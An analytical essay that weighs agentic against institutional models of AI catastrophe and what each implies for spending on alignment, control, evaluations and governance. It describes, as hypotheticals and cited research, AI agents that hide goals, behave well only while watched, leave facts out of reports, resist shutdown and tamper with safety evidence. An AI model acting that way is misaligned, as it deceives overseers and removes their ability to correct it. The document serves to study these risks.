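# Research and governance priorities under agentic and institutional models of AI risk

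## The two risk models and the choice they bear on

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence disagree about what the main danger is. On the agentic model, it is that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and gain power to do so. On the institutional model, it is that firms, governments and other institutions will shift decisions and income from people to AI under ordinary incentives such as cost and speed, even if every AI system follows its instructions. The disagreement matters in practice because money, skilled staff and political attention for AI safety are scarce, and the two models imply different uses for them.

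### One firm, two ways to lose control

Suppose a pump manufacturer hands its purchasing to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks and make choices with little supervision. The agents compare suppliers, negotiate prices, place orders and pay invoices.

In the agentic version, training rewarded the agents for low prices and punctual deliveries, but one of them learned a similar but different goal, to keep as much spending as possible under its own management. It buys well while managers check its work, because they would replace an agent that bought badly. Over time it moves contracts to suppliers whose software deals only with it, and it leaves the awkward parts out of its reports. When the firm tries to switch it off, half the supply chain runs through arrangements that nobody can reconstruct. The agent can do all this without malice, because money, access and continued operation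 help with almost any goal, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

In the institutional version, every agent obeys, the reports are accurate, and any manager could stop an agent by telling it to. At first the managers approve each order, which takes two days. Then a rival drops its approvals and starts getting the cheap steel. So the managers approve only orders above $10,000, later only those above $1 million, and eventually they just read a monthly summary. Buyers retire and the firm does not replace them. After some years, nobody at the firm can tell a good steel contract from a bad one without asking an agent. The managers still have the authority to take purchasing back, but the firm would lose its customers if it did so alone. If the same thing happens in other departments and other firms, then in ministries and armies, people no longer control the society they nominally run.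 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

Two changes to the scenario distinguish the agentic risk from the institutional one. If the agent reliably wanted what the firm wants, the agentic risk would disappear, but the institutional risk would remain unchanged. If the firm had no rivals, its managers could keep approving orders, but an agent with a hidden goal would still have that goal.

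The two dangers call for different remedies. The firm can address the agentic danger through alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend), control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do, through monitoring and restricted permissions) and evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do). A single firm can't do much about the institutional danger, because the pressure comes from outside. Addressing that danger requires institutional design, which is work on the rules, offices and procedures through which people govern firms, markets and states. A small example would be a law requiring every pump maker to have a person sign large contracts.

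The official *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a similar line between "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to systems too fast or opaque to supervise. The institutional model has also reached the general press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hammer maker that must dismiss its staff or close once a competitor buys robots, and presents this as the start of gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment, a term from a 2025 paper that Jan Kulveit co-wrote, is the best-known institutional scenario, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps.

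### Where the models come from

The agentic tradition is the older of the two. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two dangers of AI that are less dramatic than those in films. He calls one of them "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning makes it much more powerful. As a result, reducing reported crimes becomes easier than preventing crime, and raising people's wealth on paper becomes easier than increasing their effective control over resources. In this scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures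 produce better and better numbers, people understand less and less about how those numbers are achieved, and attempts to fix the problem have to rely on the same methods.

The other danger, "going out with a bang", concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well as long as people select for high scores. Such systems remain useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, say during a war or a serious cyberattack. Once society is that dependent, the systems no longer benefit from behaving well.

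Christiano's whimper story resembles an early version of the institutional model but only partly fits it. He presents both of his stories as what follows if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. The systems in the whimper story are therefore pursuing the wrong goals, unlike the pump maker's agents in the institutional version.

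Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) moved the emphasis from individual AI systems to the process that connects them. In its central story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hesitate fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no human input and eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch tells three versions of the story, in which managers lose their jobs first, engineers do, or banks keep pace by automating themselves, and all three end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, that person soon rejoins the others, so redirecting the whole group can be easier than holding back one member.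 Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system, or one company, may not stop the process.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI harms by who is accountable for them, break the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it benefits its users.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand over control, both to work faster internally and to close deals faster with other automated firms.
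3. People cannot agree when, or how far, to slow down.
4. The closed loop of firms then has no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a small-scale precedent. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though humans managed to reverse that crash.

The production web also mixes the two models. Its companies follow objectives learned by imitating business leaders and encoded in networks that nobody can interpret, and in the story people eventually recognise that those objectives are misaligned with human survival. A sceptic can fairly ask why a firm would take part if its AI truly served its shareholders, who also need air and water. Critch would have to answer that competition leaves each firm no acceptable way to drop out. How far that is true is probably the deepest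 disagreement between proponents of the two models.

Kasirzadeh introduces a distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The two differ in their source (one superintelligence or many ordinary systems), in how harm spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors) and in how it develops (runaway acceleration or slow compounding). In the paper's example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents.

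Kasirzadeh's "decisive" risks overlap with the agentic model and "accumulative" risks with the institutional one, but the two distinctions differ. Kasirzadeh sorts catastrophes by their causal path and speed, whereas the agentic and institutional models differ over whether an AI system's own goals drive the loss. An AI purchasing agent with a hidden goal might take ten years to achieve it, while trading programs that follow their instructions can crash a market in an afternoon. The 2040 scenario also includes criminals and bioterrorists, who fit neither model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys the terminology, likewise lists speed separately from the division into active and passive.

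*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. This is a fair point, though the agentic model relies on much the same assumption.

### Scenarios that fall between

The two purchasing stories can happen together. The managers stop checking orders because their rivals have stopped, and an agent with a goal of its own exploits the lack of checks. Competition removes the safeguard and the misaligned goal causes the damage, so the case could fit either model. Christiano expects something like this, with a rapid shift from the whimper to the bang, and sees no clear line between a system whose measurable target has broken down and one that no longer pursues the target.

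Obedient AI in the wrong hands is even harder to classify. Suppose the chief executive instructs the agents to route contracts through companies that the executive secretly owns. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and argues that most technical and governance work doesn't require knowing whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. At the scale of a country, the result would be power concentration, a small group's lasting control over everyone else. Better alignment to the executive's wishes makes the contract scheme easier, whereas monitoring the agents' actions would help against both the executive and a rogue agent.

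*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the two dangers as successive phases, both of which humanity has to survive. Those who survive the first must still find a way for people to keep effective control while AI outperforms them in essentially every domain. If that is right, people have to decide what to work on now rather than which model is true.

### Why the likelier danger may not deserve the next dollar

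That choice looks different depending on who makes it. A foundation divides grants, while a government divides staff, legal authority and the few AI bills its legislature will pass in a session. An AI laboratory divides researchers' time and computing power, and decides how long to delay a product for safety. An individual mostly has one career, which is hard to divide. Others already put money and effort into this work, so each of these actors needs to know the marginal value of each kind of work. Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or effort would do, as opposed to the average good of all the units so far.

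Marginal value depends on the size of the danger, its tractability, and its neglectedness. Tractability is how much a given amount of effort reduces a problem. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives relative to its size, and it matters because the first people in a field can usually take the best opportunities.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these interact. Suppose that each doubling of a field's yearly budget removes a fixed share of the danger it addresses. If the danger has probability *p*, each doubling removes a share *s*, and the field already spends *x*, then an extra amount *d* lowers the probability of catastrophe by

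*p* × *s* × log₂((*x* + *d*) / *x*).

| | Probability | Current budget | Share removed per doubling | Effect of the next $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic danger | 20% | $200 million | 2% | 0.028 percentage points |
| Institutional danger | 10% | $10 million | 2% | 0.2 percentage points |

The agentic danger is twice as likely as the institutional one, but the next $10 million does about seven times as much good if spent on the institutional danger, because it doubles that field's $10 million budget and would add only a twentieth to the agentic field's $200 million. This advantage shrinks as institutional funding grows. Once the institutional field spends $100 million, half as much as the agentic field, an extra dollar does equal good in either.

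Neglect alone doesn't make institutional work the better investment, though. If the institutional share is 0.2% per doubling instead of 2%, as it might be if nobody really knows how to redesign an economy, the next $10 million removes only 0.02 percentage points of risk, and agentic work is again the better use of the money. The formula also assumes smoothly diminishing returns, which would mislead a funder if a field achieved nothing below some minimum scale.

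Estimates of these quantities are rough. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guesses that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, says the number is made up, and adds that early work could cut the loss by a big chunk. He considers both size and tractability, and such reasoning may not get any better than this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds of AI wiping out humanity.

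There is slightly more evidence on neglectedness. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* observed that active, unintentional loss of control had received the largest share of attention from researchers in the field. Priorities have since shifted somewhat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added "societal resilience" as a fourth research area alongside risk assessment, development and control. But the term mainly refers to preparing society for AI failures and misuse, which is a different problem from keeping managers in charge of purchasing.

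### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Conceptual argument can establish what work would be needed if either model were true, and whether solving one problem would also solve the other, but not how likely either danger is.

Experiments on AI systems can show whether systems deceive their overseers, resist correction or game their targets under test conditions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 such studies on eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control to power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They gave no study a high mark for how well its results carry over to real deployment. Perhaps no study can earn one for the most dangerous properties, because responsible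 researchers will not reproduce them under real conditions. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues excluded passive and delegated loss of control, so anyone dividing a budget can use their verdict to assess the agentic model but not the institutional one.

Research under the institutional model needs experiments on people, which can test whether human reviewers catch an AI system's errors, what people do with income that does not depend on work, and whether groups decide well with AI assistance. The results bear mainly on tractability. For example, if reviewers approve nearly everything, a law that requires a human signature achieves little.

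Incident records and economic data reflect real-world conditions better than laboratory evidence does, but their causes are harder to identify. The institutional model predicts a fall in junior hiring, but ordinary automation would also produce one without leading to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds gaps relevant to both models: too little detailed modelling of how loss of control would happen, and too little data connecting AI use to employment.

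Surveys of experts can show what informed people recommend, and grant records can show how much funding each field receives. They are the most direct evidence of how neglected a field is. A small budget may mean that funders overlooked the field, or that they examined it and found few projects worth funding.

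## Why the agentic model favours alignment, control and evaluations

On the agentic model, several things must go wrong in sequence before people lose power to AI systems, and work on any of them could break the sequence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides it into six premises and puts a probability on each. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had in mind AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do. The argument runs as follows, for the period up to 2070:

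1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
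6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for the third premise, for example, is the probability that alignment is much harder in a world where powerful planning systems are feasible and people badly want them. Conditional probabilities of this kind multiply to give the probability that all six premises hold:

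0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The 5% estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable, got totals from about 1% to 40% by using lower and higher values, and by May 2022 had raised the estimate to more than 10%. The method can also bias the result. Someone who assigns 80% to every premise because they hesitate to go higher will get 51% from an argument with three premises and 26% from the same argument split into six. A catastrophe could also happen even if one premise were false, for example if a laboratory built a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

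Carlsmith's estimates for the first two premises are the most outdated. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI systems that operate computers and carry out research projects, and expects their successors to drive more and more of their own development. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives an overall estimate of about 10%.

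### Matching work to premises

Carlsmith sets aside the question of what to do about the risk, but his arithmetic can help set priorities. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total risk, so priorities should depend on how much effort it takes to cut each probability by a given proportion. Comparing cuts in percentage points can mislead, because taking ten points off the third premise removes a quarter of the risk, while taking ten points off the sixth removes about a tenth.

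| Premise | Work that could lower it |
|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | Limits on computing power |
| 2. Strong incentives | Liability, treaties, specialised tools that do the same jobs without long-range planning |
| 3. Hard to align | Technical alignment, evaluations that expose misalignment |
| 4. Deployed, then seeks power | Evaluations, release rules, control |
| 5. Succeeds on a large scale | Control, computer security, incident reporting, the ability to withdraw a system |
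| 6. Amounts to a catastrophe | Very little |

Governments could affect the first two premises, but safety researchers mostly can't, so technical work clusters around the third, fourth and fifth. Halving the probability of each of those three would cut Carlsmith's total from 5% to about 0.6%. This assumes that the protections fail independently, which they may not, because a system that can fool its evaluators has a good chance of fooling its monitors too.

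The third premise compares the difficulty of building an aligned system with that of building a misaligned one that looks good enough to deploy. This matters for alignment research because the premise can still hold after somebody has "solved" alignment. If an aligned purchasing agent costs the pump maker twice as much as an unreliable one, many firms will buy the unreliable one. Researchers call the extra cost an alignment tax.

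A system that visibly misbehaves in evaluations stops looking attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, except where a system actively deceives its testers. A system can't hold back bad behaviour until after testing unless it has situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore examines situational awareness as a separate claim.

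### What the laboratories propose

The laboratories' published agendas follow much the same pattern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train a system to have the intended goals, which requires good feedback on work that people can no longer judge unaided. For instance, two copies of a system might point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second is control, in which developers treat the system like an employee they have reason to distrust.

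Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal of its own and hides this from its overseers. They think AI systems will very likely become able to plan, and that training will probably reward some kind of misaligned goal. They are least sure whether such goals would extend over long periods. Their estimates range from "very unlikely" to "plausible", and they had not seen it happen at the time of writing. Much of the disagreement over Carlsmith's third and fourth premises is about this question.

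Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says a developer could call a system safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, because it is sufficiently aligned, or because its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one. Research on the problems the paper lists would supply evidence for each of these grounds, from better tests of ability and alignment to work on what a system is "thinking" when it answers. The first ground disappears as systems become more capable, and the third, control, suits only systems too weak to get around their safeguards, so in the long run the case for safety depends almost entirely on alignment. OpenAI's monitoring has relied mainly on reading the reasoning that its AI systems write out before they act, but Pachocki reports that the company can already rely on this less and less.

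DeepMind's plan leaves out what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, harms that no person or AI system intends and that build up slowly enough for people, in principle, to counteract them. Their examples include AI gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, which is the process the institutional model describes. They think a single technical solution is unlikely and expect many of these risks to need new norms or institutions, which they say a developer is poorly placed to supply. Better alignment methods would at least make it easier to put a solution into practice. It is sensible for a laboratory to concentrate on the technical work, and Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important". But a funder who adopted the laboratory's priorities would also leave out structural risks.

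### A few developers, before deployment

Misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, is a property of the AI system itself. Testers can look for it by examining the system, at least on particular inputs, whereas judging misuse or a structural risk means looking at how people use the system. Only a few companies train the most capable systems. If one of them finds and removes a hidden goal in its agents, it protects every pump maker that later buys them, without those firms having to do anything.

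Shah and colleagues recommend releasing most technologies in stages, watching for harm and fixing what goes wrong. They reject this approach for harms that could affect all of humanity, and cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to show by calculation that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. Waiting for harm is even riskier with power-seeking systems because they may behave well until people can no longer correct them, as in Christiano's "bang" story.

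Testing "before deployment" has to mean testing before a company uses the system internally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to lie mainly inside AI companies, where a system could influence the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence about their safety. A legal duty to test that began only at public release would not cover this internal use.

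### The governance that follows

Even a well-tested system poses a problem if its developer has the wrong incentives. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not enough for everyone else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a system would earn a company $2 billion, and that a disaster would cost the company $50 billion and society $1 trillion. At a 10% chance of disaster, the company's expected loss is $5 billion, more than it would earn, so it doesn't release the system. If alignment research then cuts the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to $1 billion and the company releases it, exposing society to an expected loss of $20 billion where before there was none. In Carlsmith's argument, progress on the third premise has made the fourth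 more likely. Guest and colleagues propose licensing, which would let a regulator block such a release, and outside audits of the developer's alignment claims.

The case for incident reporting follows from the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith doubts that damage would reach $1 trillion partly because smaller failures would come first and prompt recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. These responses will follow only if people outside the company hear about the failures.

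Anthropic's policy ties protections to thresholds of AI ability. One threshold is the point at which AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Beyond it, the company recommends that any developer make a strong case that its systems have no dangerous goals, and that reviewers allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to bringing its own systems' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

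The objection is fair, but the episode also shows that a voluntary threshold does little to restrain developers once competition is fierce. Anthropic itself now says it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Pachocki likewise wants mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, with voluntary slowdowns until those bars exist. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg says in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that AGI "can and should be regulated".

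A regulator would still have to decide what level of safety to require. Safety engineers in other industries can start from goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds unresolved problems at every stage of managing AI risk, including how much risk to accept and when to deploy. It also notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. Outside assessment is at an early stage too. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but the company still selects them.

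### If alignment is easy, or nearly impossible

The agentic model favours alignment research only if that research makes a difference. Some people think little more of it is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

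If Carlsmith's third premise fell from 40% to 5%, the total would drop to about 0.6%, and further alignment research could remove at most that much. Evaluations would keep more of their value, because people need them to find out whether alignment is easy. Rules that make every developer use the methods that work would also keep more of their value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer also cites, thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adds that an aligned system can serve a malicious person very well, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. The paper would put more weight on robustness, control and especially governance.

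Optimism about alignment may be premature. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is encouraged by how well simple training methods worked on Anthropic's systems during 2025, but calls this "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what those systems produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is improving as systems become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In September 2026, after further progress, Pachocki still thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

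If alignment were close to impossible, setting the third premise to 100% would raise Carlsmith's total to 13%, and probably higher, because the later premises would also become more likely. More alignment research would achieve almost nothing, however large the danger. Money would do more good if it went to securing agreements not to build such systems, which would make the second premise less likely, and to experiments that demonstrate the problem clearly enough to persuade governments. Control could provide some extra time.

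Alignment research is therefore most valuable when the problem is hard but solvable with effort. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom Transformer quotes, believes this is the case and has written that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* argues that uncertainty about the difficulty is a reason to spread research across easy, intermediate and very difficult cases, which seems right as long as nobody can tell which case is the real one.

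### If developers would pay for it anyway

Alignment also makes products better, so AI companies have their own reasons to fund the work. For example, a purchasing agent is easier to sell to a pump maker if it does what the pump maker wants. Guest and colleagues concluded in 2023 that governments and foundations should favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risk over work that mainly makes AI more useful.

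*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that a company spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. If a foundation pays for commercially useful safety research, the essay says, the company can reach the same point with less of its own money, so the foundation adds roughly nothing. The essay also argues that companies' incentive to spend on safety grew much stronger after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

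Extra funding would achieve less if it even partly displaced companies' own spending. In the invented example used earlier, $10 million of extra agentic work lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.028 percentage points. If companies responded by cutting $8 million from their own spending on this work, the reduction would shrink to about 0.006 points.

The essay also describes a second, less obvious effect, in which visible failures make companies and governments more careful, their care reduces the number of visible failures, and they then relax. Safety work that only prevents small incidents might therefore achieve little in the long run. The essay even suggests that companies should perhaps not adopt control techniques yet, so that warning signs can appear while AI is still too weak to take over. This is dangerous because it works only if people recognise in time when AI has become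 strong enough to do so, and the essay leaves open when companies should start using the techniques.

The displacement argument is stronger, but it applies unevenly. Companies pay to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation, so they have most reason to fix failures that customers can see. A system that behaves well for years while it waits for an opportunity creates none of those pressures until it is too late. Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for an assessor who could block their next release. Outside money can still add a good deal in both areas, and in ambitious alignment research that no current product needs.

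The essay recommends policy advocacy and research on how to verify an international treaty, which it describes as far less well funded than technical safety. So a funder who fully accepts the agentic model might still spend the next dollar on governance. That money would go towards deciding which AI systems companies may build and release, and would do little to keep the pump maker's managers in charge of purchasing.

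## Why the institutional model favours institutional design, human participation and economic policy

The pump maker's managers lost control of purchasing once the firm could do without their judgement. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without human work and thought. AI that does both more cheaply would remove that protection. If so, people need ways to keep institutions serving them once those institutions can run without them.

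### When institutions stop needing people

People have two kinds of influence over institutions. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote or choose what to buy. Implicit influence arises without anyone having to intend it, because institutions depend on people. A government that wants taxes, soldiers and working hospitals has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if its ministers care only about power.

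| System | Explicit influence | Implicit influence | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, investing, owning shares | Firms need workers, so they pay wages | Automated firms hire few people and sell mainly to each other |
| State | Voting, petitions, lawsuits | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | AI firms pay the taxes, and AI does the administration and policing |
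| Culture | Choosing what to read, watch and believe | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI produces and passes on ideas without people |

The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people because of both kinds of influence.
2. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI, which reduces implicit influence.
3. Explicit influence then weakens too. A shopper needs an income, and a voter needs a government that would find it costly to ignore the result.
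4. AI also pursues existing incentives more effectively, including bad ones, such as keeping people in front of a screen.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Rich automated firms can pay for political campaigns, for example, and the winners can write laws that suit automated firms.
6. Eventually people can't recover their influence, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

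The argument depends most on its third step. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, defended that step in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He argued that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. Wiblin asked why people couldn't simply own the AI and live off the profits. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the early industrialists, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he couldn't conclusively rule out people collecting a small rent forever.

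Pensioners are an awkward case for this view, because they do little paid work and yet democracies spend heavily on them. Perhaps workers support this spending because they expect to retire, in which case it might not last if people no longer work. Or perhaps votes, law and family feeling protect people more than the argument allows. Norway supports the second explanation, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and stayed one after the state began to receive oil money. One country can't settle the matter, but it suggests that strong institutions help most if they exist before the money arrives.

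The last step depends on what counts as permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that definition, work that preserves a means of restoring human influence reduces the danger even if it doesn't slow delegation.

### Limits on AI and the problem with redistribution

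Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and studying how to align whole systems of people, institutions and AI.

The most familiar measures are limits on AI. A legislature could require human oversight of critical decisions, bar AI systems from owning assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to keep people in important roles. The paper treats such measures mostly as stopgaps, because each one sacrifices something valuable, and the larger the sacrifice, the more firms gain by evading the measure.

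If the law that makes a person sign every large pump contract costs the manufacturer $100,000 a year in slower deals, the manufacturer will probably comply. If automated trading later becomes so fast that the same review costs $20 million in lost orders, the firm has a strong incentive to split its contracts into pieces just below the legal threshold, or to hire one clerk to sign a thousand a day. A foreign competitor may not be subject to the law. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight at every election and then yield to this kind of pressure.

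Even so, a temporary limit can be worthwhile. Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's co-authors, writes in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) that red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". How much a limit helps therefore depends on what people do while it lasts.

Redistribution looks more durable because it lets automation proceed and shares the proceeds. However, Kulveit and colleagues warn that it can shift the burden from the economy to the state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from company profits. A general strike would threaten most of its income. After automation, it raises $300 billion, only $10 billion of it from workers, and its largest expense is $150 billion in cash support for citizens. Citizens may be richer than before,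 but their living standards now depend on the government, and a strike would threaten only about 3% of its revenue.

Duvenaud adds that a fixed budget for universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would set citizens against one another, because each group could gain only at another's expense. He acknowledges that they might instead unite to demand a larger budget.

People without wages will need money, so redistribution is still a good idea, but its form matters. An annual payment that the legislature can cut in any budget gives people less security than shares in automated firms held in their own names. Shares are imperfect protection too, because they have value only while courts enforce property rights, and Douglas doubts that property rights will continue to protect human influence by default.

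### Would a personal AI for everyone be enough?

To strengthen human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and laws and institutions that people can still understand. They also suggest AI delegates, which argue and bargain for a particular person.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks most of the problem could be resolved by giving every person a capable, loyal AI representative. It would earn returns on their savings as good as anyone else's and warn them when a company was slipping out of its shareholders' control or a government out of its voters'. To make this more likely, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their systems, so that those firms could compete to offer the version that best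 serves its user. Greenblatt also recommends raising public awareness, and supports redistribution but expects less from work on it now. Greenblatt, who wrote the post in about an hour and a half, doubts that all humans would lose power this way, but thinks a small group might well end up with most of it.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) disagrees about how much delegates would help. States and corporations, he points out, are also strategic actors and will have AI too, probably more of it. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that the difficulty is timing. As long as users' own skill and attention matter, a company's legal department will get more out of AI than a warehouse worker will, and by the time skill and attention stop mattering, the worker will already have lost. Another commenter replies that the powerful are not a single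 group, and that rival factions with good AI would block some of one another's schemes.

An AI delegate that bargains on a person's behalf needs something to bargain with. It is most useful to someone who has a wage, savings or a vote that counts, which is a reason to protect those things early. Delegates also depend on the technical alignment work that the agentic model favours, because a delegate that secretly served its manufacturer would leave its user worse off than having no delegate.

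### Research that could start now

Aligning whole systems is the vaguest of the four proposals. Douglas describes the goal as a "friendly Leviathan", a state neither too strong nor absent, and wants a theory of how such a system and the people within it shape each other. Citizens influence their government, but schools, media and laws also influence what citizens want, so giving individuals more power wouldn't fully solve the problem. Greenblatt considers this research relatively hard and would leave it to aligned AI advisers. Douglas also guesses that people may have to wait for aligned AI to solve the problem, but thinks they should try in the meantime.

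Much of Douglas's list is more modest. Historians could study who gained and lost influence, and how, as the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms spread. Social scientists could examine when property rights and currencies have broken down, which many economic models assume won't happen. Computer scientists could run simulations with hundreds of AI agents to see which ideas spread among them and whether the group can escape a bad but stable situation. Other projects would describe a good future in enough detail to aim for, or work out how gradual disempowerment interacts with misalignment and coups, for instance if a government put all advanced AI in one national laboratory.

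Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these in 10 to 20 hours. That is fairly good evidence that they are neglected, but weaker evidence that they are tractable, because a good essay on the printing press may not change what any government does.

Douglas also warns against attributing the whole problem to competition. Even without rivals, the pump maker's managers might gradually start accepting whatever the agents recommend because it is less work. A world government that suppressed competition between firms and countries would still have officials who compete for favour and citizens whose habits harm them.

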